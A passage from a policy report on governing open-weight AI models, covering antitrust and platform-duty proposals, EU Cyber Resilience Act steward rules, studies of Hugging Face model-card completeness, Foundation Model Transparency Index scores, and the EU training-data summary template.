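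The Manhattan Institute's memo concedes that its scheme would work only in a narrow range of cases. A release must beat Chinese models, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the developer's intellectual property. That range could disappear, because the best open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind the frontier. A model that beats them would be close to the frontier itself, and an honest evaluator might have to fail it. If the company kept its antitrust protection anyway, it would benefit without releasing anything, and if it lost the protection, it would have a strong reason to press for a lenient evaluation.

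Companies can also refuse the trade, and they would accept it only if they valued antitrust protection more than the sales they would lose to their own open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open weights, though OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights a few days later. Other proposals, including those in Lawfare, would legally protect safety cooperation without requiring companies to release anything. If that cooperation reduces the risk of a catastrophe, there seems to be little reason for the public to go without it whenever a company prefers to keep its weights closed.

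The best reply is that cooperation can hurt competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences whether a rival's model clears it. Regular open releases would leave customers with alternatives but do less for transparency, because the trade is for weights and a risk evaluation, neither of which reveals much about training data.

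### Duties on platforms and stewards

Governments could also regulate the organisations between a developer and its users. For example, a law could forbid hosting platforms from listing a model until its developer had filled in certain fields on the model card, such as the sources of its training data and the results of its safety tests. Software would have to do most of the checking, because Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

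Software can easily detect an empty field in a model card, but it can't verify that a developer ran the tests it describes. Automated checks work better on the model files themselves. Özcan and colleagues support wider use of tools such as Guardian, a scanner connected to Hugging Face that looks for hidden backdoors and for code that could attack the user's computer. It has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. A model could pass such a scan and still give good advice on making a weapon. Platform duties would therefore improve disclosure most among the many small developers who leave a model card blank out of haste, and least at companies that prefer to keep their data secret.

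The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software, already gives some intermediaries, called "open-source software stewards", lighter duties than manufacturers. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes stewards as foundations, non-profits or companies that support open-source projects without directly commercialising them. According to OpenSSF's *Stewards playbook*, one steward can support several projects, and many projects don't need one.

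A steward must adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, the policy must encourage developers to build secure products, deal with vulnerabilities and report them voluntarily. It can reflect the kind of organisation the steward is. This duty applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act. Stewards' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. Unlike manufacturers, stewards face no administrative fines for non-compliance, as heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

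A written policy that isn't enforced by fines resembles Responsible Care, which didn't reduce chemical pollution. But manufacturers who build open-source components into their products must check them and do face fines, so they have a good reason to favour well-run projects. The Act also lets the European Commission set up voluntary schemes to attest that open-source software is secure, which would make those checks easier. A similar law for AI could penalise companies that sell products built with a model, but not the volunteers who maintain it.

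Legislators wrote the steward rules for software, and it is unclear whether the rules cover model weights or the sites that host them. The rules are more useful for AI as a precedent than as a source of duties.

| Design | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release graded by risk | Safety institutes set thresholds; governments give them force | Developers, then safety institutes | No fixed penalty in *Beyond the Binary*; Third Way would block the release |
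| Exemption for openness | A legislature | A regulator | The developer owes the full duties, with fines if it hasn't met them |
| Antitrust exchange | Congress | An independent evaluator | Presumably, loss of antitrust protection |
| Documentation rules for platforms | A legislature, or the platform itself | The platform's software and staff | The platform refuses or removes the model |
| Steward regime | EU legislators; each steward writes its own policy | Public authorities | No administrative fine for the steward |

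## How projects on open hosting platforms document their models

Self-regulation depends on developers describing their models without a legal duty to do so. Hugging Face is the best place to find out whether they do, because it is the largest site for sharing models, its model cards are public, and developers can upload a model with a blank card or none at all. Developers there range from Google and Alibaba to university groups and individuals.

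### How many models have a card

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, though its counts work out to 42.8%. By either figure, more than half the models had no card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

By September 2026 the site had about three million models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the models' cards to see how often developers mention the EU's AI Act. They found a card file for 2,012,244 of 3,030,698 models, or 66.4%. The share has risen a good deal in four years, but about a million models still have no card file. The count also doesn't measure the cards' quality, because it includes empty files.

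Most of the missing model cards probably matter little, because hardly anyone uses most of the models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with 1.9 million Hugging Face models at least six months old. About half were under 300 megabytes, and repositories that small often contain no model files. Of the 967,002 larger ones, only 66,909 had two or more "likes". Someone who uploads an experiment and forgets about it has little reason to document it.

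Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications that people build on top of models. A Space won't run without a card file containing its settings, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one for 99.5% of Spaces. A platform can evidently get almost everyone to supply a file by making its software depend on that file. Honest descriptions of risks would be harder to get this way, because software can check whether the settings work but not whether the description is true.

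### What developers write

Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 cards for keywords indicating each standard section. They then compared all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

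Most developers described some part of how they trained the model, such as the settings or the data. Far fewer described how well the model worked or where it failed. This may be partly because limitations are hard to write about. Hugging Face's research found that users struggled most with the sections on limitations and uses. The most popular models had much better cards, but more than half of those cards still had no evaluation section.

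Among the top 100 models that had a limitations section, 89.2% of those sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production. Such disclaimers help protect the developer, but users can't learn from them what goes wrong or how often.

Liang and colleagues found only 639 environmental sections, and 542 of them came from tools that build a model automatically and write part of its card. Most developers who disclosed their model's carbon emissions in these sections did so because their software did it for them. Automating disclosure is an easy way to improve documentation, and it needs neither a law nor much goodwill. But it works only for facts that software can easily record, such as energy use or training settings, and not for a developer's reasons for thinking a model was safe to release.

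### The 500 most downloaded models

The most popular models matter far more than the average upload. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded on 11 January 2026 in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
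| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Publishing a model card has clearly become the norm for these models. Little of this is due to the EU AI Act, because the Act doesn't require anyone to publish one.

Acceptable use policies are much less common, although the figure depends on how one treats Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the models' cards and licences don't refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Including it would raise the share with a policy from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since a developer who reads the card and the licence would have no idea that the policy exists. Most of the 500 models, 61.4%, come with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow practically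 any use. Policies mostly accompany licences that companies wrote themselves, such as Meta's for Llama. (Whether a policy binds anyone is a separate legal question.)

Chae and colleagues also tested whether more popular models had more thorough documentation. They counted governance-related keywords in each model card and compared the counts with the model's total downloads. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, whichever type of curve they fitted to the data.

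Knowing who made a model was much more informative. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related words, while Qwen's contained few. Chae and colleagues used software to group cards with similar text, and several groups corresponded to particular developers. This suggests that companies follow their own habits and templates, whatever their users want.

That fits poorly with the theory that reputation will drive disclosure, but it makes the problem easier to fix. By improving its standard model card, Alibaba could improve the documentation of nearly a fifth of the 500 most downloaded models. A regulator could change what most users see by persuading or compelling only a few companies.

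Chae and colleagues think the cards leave out what they call a model's heritage. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model judge its answers during training. A company that builds on the result then can't tell whether the model refuses a request because of its developer's choices or because it learned to imitate another company's model. Developers rarely disclose this use of other models in any standard form. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with specific questions about heritage, along with standard use policies and a licence designed for open models. They look mainly to platforms and communities to enforce a minimum standard of disclosure. They also warn developers that weak voluntary documentation may bring stricter regulation.

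### What counting words can miss

The 75.2% figure for safety-specific fields is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched for safety information using lists of words grouped by type of risk. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any word that begins with "capabilit" or "danger", so a card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as covering these weapons. It would also count as covering information security, because that list contains "capabilities" too. The search found these two types of risk most often, in 256 and 288 cards respectively, but the number of cards that discuss weapons is probably far smaller. The list for harmful bias includes "bias", which is also a technical term for part of a neural network.

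Better keyword lists would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't distinguish a test result from a vague warning. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone tested it. A keyword search can't detect when a developer ran a test and left out the result. It can also be unfair to developers, since a company that puts its safety tests in a separate technical report gets no credit for them.

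In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people compared every model card with the 39 items in Hugging Face's template and recorded whether the information was complete, partial or missing. 96% of the cards had no information about bias, risks and limitations, and 68% had none about training data.

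These numbers are much worse than those for the 500 most downloaded models overall, but the two groups are very different. Sentiment models are specialised, and most of the cards that Kadasi and colleagues studied belong to models that almost nobody uses. The top 100 of the 1,207 models they identified accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads.

For 23% of the models, the readers couldn't work out which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative". Such a model might output "LABEL_1" with no explanation anywhere. No developer gains from hiding this information, because without it the model is nearly useless to anyone else. A lot of poor documentation must therefore come from carelessness, which a good template or a reminder from the platform could reduce. A reminder won't solve the separate problem of commercial secrecy.

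Kadasi and colleagues also claim that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, but their evidence doesn't support this. The researchers usually didn't know which data a developer had used for testing, so they ran the models on other data from a similar field. Models often do worse on unfamiliar data, so a lower score on the new data doesn't show that the developer overstated the original one.

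Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards of many kinds and found much better documentation. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially. The sample can't be typical of the whole platform, where a third of models have no card. But its cards also covered technical facts more often than risks, as Liang and colleagues had found three years earlier.

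Mamirov and colleagues also built a scoring system, partly from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, and had three language models use it to grade the public documentation of 50 models. The largest gaps concerned deception, false statements and child safety. The scores don't measure compliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because Annex IV covers documentation for high-risk AI systems, while Annexes XI and XII cover general-purpose models. Mamirov and colleagues chose to give 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, based on their own view of what matters most.

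The cards and the documents of five leading companies used 947 different section headings, 97 of which covered how to use a model. A person can cope with this when reading one card, but it makes comparing hundreds of models very laborious. A shared format would help, whether a platform or a government imposed it.

Even good model cards tend to leave out security and privacy measures. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examines ten cards closely, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten explained something about the data, the training or the results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. The cards rarely explained how the developer had protected the model against attack or protected the privacy of people in the training data. Ten cards are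 too few for precise estimates, but they include some of the best available.

### Whether users reward better cards

The finding that popularity and documentation are unrelated comes only from models that were already very popular, and comparing such similar models can hide a relationship. Wu and colleagues compared a much wider range of models and found one. The most downloaded tenth of their 66,909 models had cards with a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the least downloaded 80%.

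The two groups' cards still overlap a lot in length. A random card from the popular group is longer than a random card from the other group only about 65% of the time. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. But the groups differed very little in whether their metadata (machine-readable labels) named a licence, a training data set or test results. People seem to favour models with good instructions and to care much less about the facts that a regulator or copyright holder would want.

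Kadasi and colleagues found a stronger link among sentiment models, with a correlation of 0.62 between the completeness of a model's card and its download ranking (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't show that better cards attract users, because developers may improve a card after the model becomes popular.

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on their team wrote a detailed card for each. They compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. The experiment was small and short, but it is better evidence that documentation can attract users than a correlation is.

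The employee took 40 minutes on average to write a card of about 600 words. That is very little time for a company that has spent months training a model, so unravelling should lead nearly every serious developer to publish a full card. But the employee presumably worked from public information, and couldn't have described private training data or unpublished safety tests. The experiment therefore shows that basic documentation takes little time and attracts users, but it didn't test the disclosure of more sensitive information.

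Unravelling also requires missing documentation to be a sign of low quality. Kadasi and colleagues tested their 500 models and found that the better documented ones performed only slightly better, with correlations no higher than 0.23. A user who assumed the worst about every undocumented model would often be wrong, so even if users did notice missing information, they would have only a weak reason to mark a model down for it.

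### Data sets and licences

Developers can also document their data on a separate data-set card. In March 2023, Hugging Face had 24,065 data sets and 7,433 data-set cards, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). By September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card file for 71.1% of about a million data sets. The platform's template has clearly influenced how people write these cards, since 84% of the section titles in 2023 matched its suggestions.

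However, the cards often contain little information. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 cards for popular data sets. Only 3.47% described the source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. A novelist usually could not tell from a card whether the data set contained her books. The developer of a model trained on that data might not know either, so the model card could omit this information even if the developer wrote it honestly.

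Only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of data sets on the platform declare a licence in a form that software can read, according to a finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report. Among the 500 most downloaded models, 85.0% declare a licence. Without one, users can't be sure they have permission to use a model, and the model can't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption.

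A declared licence isn't always reliable, because the developer supplies the label. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) uses these self-reported labels to trace licences from data sets to models, and cites an estimate that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in the metadata. Some of the others presumably mention it in the text of the model card, but an automatic search of the metadata for models that used a faulty or illegal data set would miss them.

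### The decline of fully open models

Disclosing training data used to be normal for developers of the most popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained, paid annotators checked what each developer had disclosed, so the figures don't depend on keywords or metadata.

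| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

In 2025, models with undisclosed training data overtook those with available data for the first time. More developers were publishing model cards, but users were moving towards models whose developers disclosed less about the data. This shift matters more than the growth in model cards for the choice between norms and law, because nobody can recover the missing information from the weights.

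The change may reflect a shift in which models are popular rather than greater secrecy among individual developers. Before late 2022, the most popular models were mostly small ones, such as Google's BERT, that classify text or represent it as numbers for a search engine. By 2025 the average downloaded model was far larger, and models that generate text or video made up more of the downloads. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more valuable. If they are right, what developers lose by disclosing training data has kept pace with the value of their models, which would explain why unravelling hasn't made disclosure more common.

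Over the same period, companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% to 37.0%, while the share for individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. The decline therefore doesn't seem to come from companies taking over from hobbyists and academics. Many of the newer contributors adapt or compress other people's models to run on ordinary computers, and they can't describe training data that the original company never disclosed. If one company doesn't disclose its data, thousands of later models can have gaps in their documentation that a norm among the people who adapt them won't fill.

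Universities and non-profits generally have less to lose by publishing their data. In 2025, universities accounted for 9.2% of downloads and non-profits for 5.4%, about the same as in earlier years. The Swiss consortium that trained its fully open model on public supercomputers belongs to this group. Open communities can copy its documentation practices for free, but they would need funding for the computing to train a comparable model.

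## How much the leading open-weight companies disclose

A few companies make the strongest open-weight models, and they have more to lose by disclosing than universities or hobbyists do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on what they tell the public about their main model. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created it and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

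### How the Index works

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, as Wan and colleagues describe it, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its acceptable use policy.

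Scores measure only how much outsiders can find out, so companies earn points for disclosing even unflattering facts. One indicator covers how a company pays and protects the people who produce its training data. A company would get the point for disclosing that it pays them miserably, but not for paying them generously without saying so.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report covering all the indicators. Seven agreed, including IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta. The researchers chose six others that seemed too important to leave out, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and searched those companies' websites, papers and model cards themselves. An AI agent also searched and found a good deal that the people had missed. A Chinese speaker did an extra search for the two Chinese companies.

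Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to send a first reply. On average, companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

Some companies evidently disclose information only when a researcher asks. The extra disclosure is good for the public, but it makes scores harder to compare, because a company that replies to the researchers can score higher than one that has equally good public documents but doesn't reply. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, never replied and has no score. The 2025 edition doesn't score Moonshot either, so it leaves out two of the leading open-weight developers of 2026.

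### A smaller fall than the averages suggest

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers gathered all the information themselves, but in 2024 they required companies to write their own reports. On average, each report included previously unpublished information about 16.6 indicators.

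The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the researchers kept only 9 of the original 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies in the Index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, and their average score is below 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, scored much higher. The evidence supports a modest decline, some of which may be due to the stricter indicators.

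Companies' participation fell more clearly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% of those contacted in 2025 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Participation should have risen if voluntary disclosure were becoming an established norm.

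### Two kinds of open developer

In 2023, open developers clearly outscored closed developers. Three of the four companies that scored well above the average, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had released the weights of their main models. Open developers still scored higher in 2024, but by a smaller margin. In both years they did much better than closed developers on data and computing.

In 2025 the five open developers scored 50 on average and the eight closed ones 35. But the open developers' scores varied widely. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Without IBM, the open developers' lead would shrink from 15 points to about 4, so the median is more revealing here than the mean. The median was 32 for open developers, which was DeepSeek's score, and 37 for closed ones.

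The table gives the share of indicators that each open developer earned on some of the main topics.

| Topic | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | All 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired its data | 100% | 92% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 31% |
| What the data contains | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Computing | 100% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| Facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 38% |
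| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Use of the model | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Impact | 86% | 71% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Monitoring after release | 100% | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 43% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all disclose far more than average on only one of these topics, facts about the model such as its size and architecture. People need most of that information to run the weights. Publishing weights therefore seems to lead companies to disclose what people need to run them, but not much more.

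Stanford HAI names four topics on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Open developers have a partial excuse on usage, since they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also run their own AI services and could publish usage figures for those. On some indicators, the Index gives companies credit for explaining that someone else holds the information.

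IBM is the only company that describes its training data well enough for outsiders to rebuild it, and the only one that lets outsiders such as auditors inspect it. AI21 Labs explains how it acquired its data but not what the data contains. In 2024 it said it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure in 2025.

### What two published numbers can show

Even partial disclosure can be useful to a regulator. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the larger model in the series, V4 Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. With the standard formula, anyone can estimate the computing used in the main training run:

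6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

That is 3% below the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The paper also describes a lot of later training, in which DeepSeek made separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Later training counts towards the threshold, so V4 Pro could easily have crossed it.

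The model card for Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that preceded K3.1 Pro, doesn't give enough information to make the same estimate. It gives 104 billion active parameters but no number of training tokens, and Nvidia, which also offers K3, lists the size of the model's training data as undisclosed. K3 would reach the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, so it is very likely above the threshold.

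### Meta and Mistral

Meta's score in the Index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. These are the two largest falls in the Index, but Meta's is much better evidence of growing secrecy.

Meta wrote its own report in both years, and both times the researchers scored a model with public weights. It lost 8 points on what went into the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on what happened afterwards. Part of this reflects stricter indicators, but Meta also published less. It had described the risks it considered for Llama 2 in a technical report, and it released no technical report at all for Llama 4. In 2024 it said how many processors it had used for training, whereas in 2025 it gave the type and the total hours but not the number. (Meta did remain the only one of the largest American technology companies to disclose anything about the environmental impact of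 training its model.)

The fall in Mistral's score reflects several changes. In 2024 the researchers scored an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, using a report that Mistral wrote. In 2025 they scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are private, and prepared the report themselves. Mistral lost all 15 points it had earned for describing data, computing and other resources. The 2025 score shows how little Mistral said about its leading closed model, but it is a poor guide to what the company discloses about its open-weight models, such as Large 4.

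### Effort, customers and the cost of candour

The researchers think a company's choices matter more than whether it publishes weights. One reason they give is effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers (54 against 25). A company that writes its own report can reveal things no search would find, such as how it organises its staff.

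Effort can't fully explain why the companies that wrote reports scored higher. They also did better on six indicators that depend on something public, such as a log of changes to the model, which the researchers could have found without help. They averaged 4.6 points on these, against 3.5 for the other companies. Companies that decline to write reports therefore seem more secretive in general, and effort partly reflects the willingness to disclose that it is supposed to explain. Meta also wrote its own report and still scored only 31.

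Customers are a more promising explanation. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests, while someone using a free chatbot rarely does. Wan and colleagues classify companies by whether they offer a mobile app, direct access for software developers, or both. Grouping the individual scores by customers and by openness gives these averages:

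| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 81 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 56 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Also or only serves consumers | 30 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28 (six companies) |

Among companies that serve consumers, publishing the weights made almost no difference to transparency scores. Among those that sell mainly to businesses, open developers scored much higher than closed ones, but there are only two companies in each group. Amazon's score of 39 also shows that having business customers doesn't guarantee transparency.

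The cost of disclosure may also matter. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and Writer puts the cost of its model at $7–8 million, both small sums in this industry. Wan and colleagues observe that companies disclose the least about computing for the models that probably used the most, and that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. IBM answered nearly every question on the Index, but this doesn't show that a company competing at the frontier could do so at the same cost.

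If business customers drive disclosure, then concern for reputation does lead companies to disclose, as defenders of self-regulation hope, but only when the buyers are businesses. DeepSeek and Alibaba became two of the most influential open developers without satisfying the Index's researchers on most topics. Their disclosures are nearly identical, with the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators.

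### Reporting on danger

A company can be open about its model's design but say little about the harm the model could do. Of the thirteen companies, twelve published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out: AI21 Labs, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue the company.

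The Index covers models from early 2025, so the documents for more recent releases are worth checking directly. Four kinds of information matter most for a model whose weights anyone can download:

- **Tests for dangerous abilities**, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Safety testing by outsiders**, who have less reason than the developer to go easy on the model.
- **Tests after modification**, in which testers first retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would.
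- **A rule for deciding on release**, which states what result would have made the company keep the weights private.

| | DeepSeek V4 (headings of the technical paper) | Kimi K3 (model card) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Not found | Not found |
| Safety testing by outsiders | Not found | Not found |
| Tests after modification | Not found | Not found |
| Rule for deciding on release | Not found | Not found |

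The DeepSeek column shows only that none of these subjects has its own section; the paper may still discuss them under other headings. Its sections cover architecture, training, benchmark results, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. The paper acknowledges some weaknesses and estimates that V4 Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. This information helps people choose a model, but not judge whether it is dangerous.

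Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists results on 45 benchmarks. Refusals appear only in a footnote to a coding test that includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks. There, Moonshot reports how often its American competitors' models refused a task or handed it to another model, which would tend to lower their scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks. The card doesn't include Kimi K3's own refusal rate.

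Moonshot did test K3 for at least one dangerous ability, but it published the results in a separate technical report and not in the card on the download page. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of that report, says the model found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. It also says the model failed to turn a vulnerability into a working attack in 75% of the tests that involved taking control of an operating system's core. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the same 47-page report, also titled *Kimi K3*, list a cyber evaluation too.

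### What outsiders found

Outsiders filled part of the gap in disclosure. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, appeared on 23 July. The institutes had the model attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

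K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The institutes caution that the network had no active defenders, and that they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to complete any task in the company's set of long, multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025. K3 had no confirmed success when Irregular gave it open-ended research on real targets.

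This supports the argument that open models are easier for independent experts to examine. The eleven days between the online launch and the planned release of the weights also gave the government institutes time to publish a warning. But both evaluations covered only cyberattacks, so they don't show whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither institute could have stopped the release, and Moonshot named no result in its card that would have led it to do so.

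Meta at least claimed to have release criteria for Muse Spark Open. Outsiders can hold a company to such criteria if it publishes them in advance.

### Promises to governments

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their voluntary safety commitments to governments. Sixteen companies made commitments to the Biden White House, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Wan and colleagues, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their word. They found the least evidence for the commitment to protect weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024.

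A company might protect its weights well without describing how, so outsiders can't tell whether these 11 companies kept their promise.

Public questioning seems to have helped. In the 2025 Index, 8 of the 13 companies described their measures against theft, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a respected outsider who keeps asking can apparently get companies to disclose things they didn't disclose after making a promise to the White House, at least where disclosure has few drawbacks for them.

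At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of companies, including Meta and Mistral, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Meta has since written a framework. Mistral disclosed no risk thresholds in the 2025 Index, more than a year after the summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed none either, but they hadn't made the promise.

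Of the five open developers in the 2025 Index, only IBM had signed the EU's code of practice by the time the Index came out. Across the whole Index, the companies that signed, including one that signed only part of the code, scored about 11 points higher on average than the others. The code appeared too late to have caused the difference, so the companies that signed were generally those that already disclosed more.

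## What happened when training-data summaries became compulsory

Answering the Transparency Index's questions and signing the EU's code of practice are voluntary, but publishing a training-data summary is compulsory for both open and closed developers. This makes the summary requirement the closest thing to a test of a transparency mandate. It also covers a topic on which Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose very little.

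The duty to publish training-data summaries began in August 2025 for new models, but developers faced no penalty for ignoring it until the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a three-part form. In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the types and rough amount of training data. In the second, the developer lists where the data came from. In the third, the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

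The list of sources matters most to outsiders. The amount of detail depends on the kind of source:

| Source of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and the type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private data sets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
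| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
| Its own users' data | Whether it used any, and which of its products the data came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

Developers must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled 100,000 websites would list 10,000 of them, while a small company that crawled as many would list 1,000. The European Commission recommends that developers also answer rights holders who ask about websites that aren't on the list, but doesn't require it.

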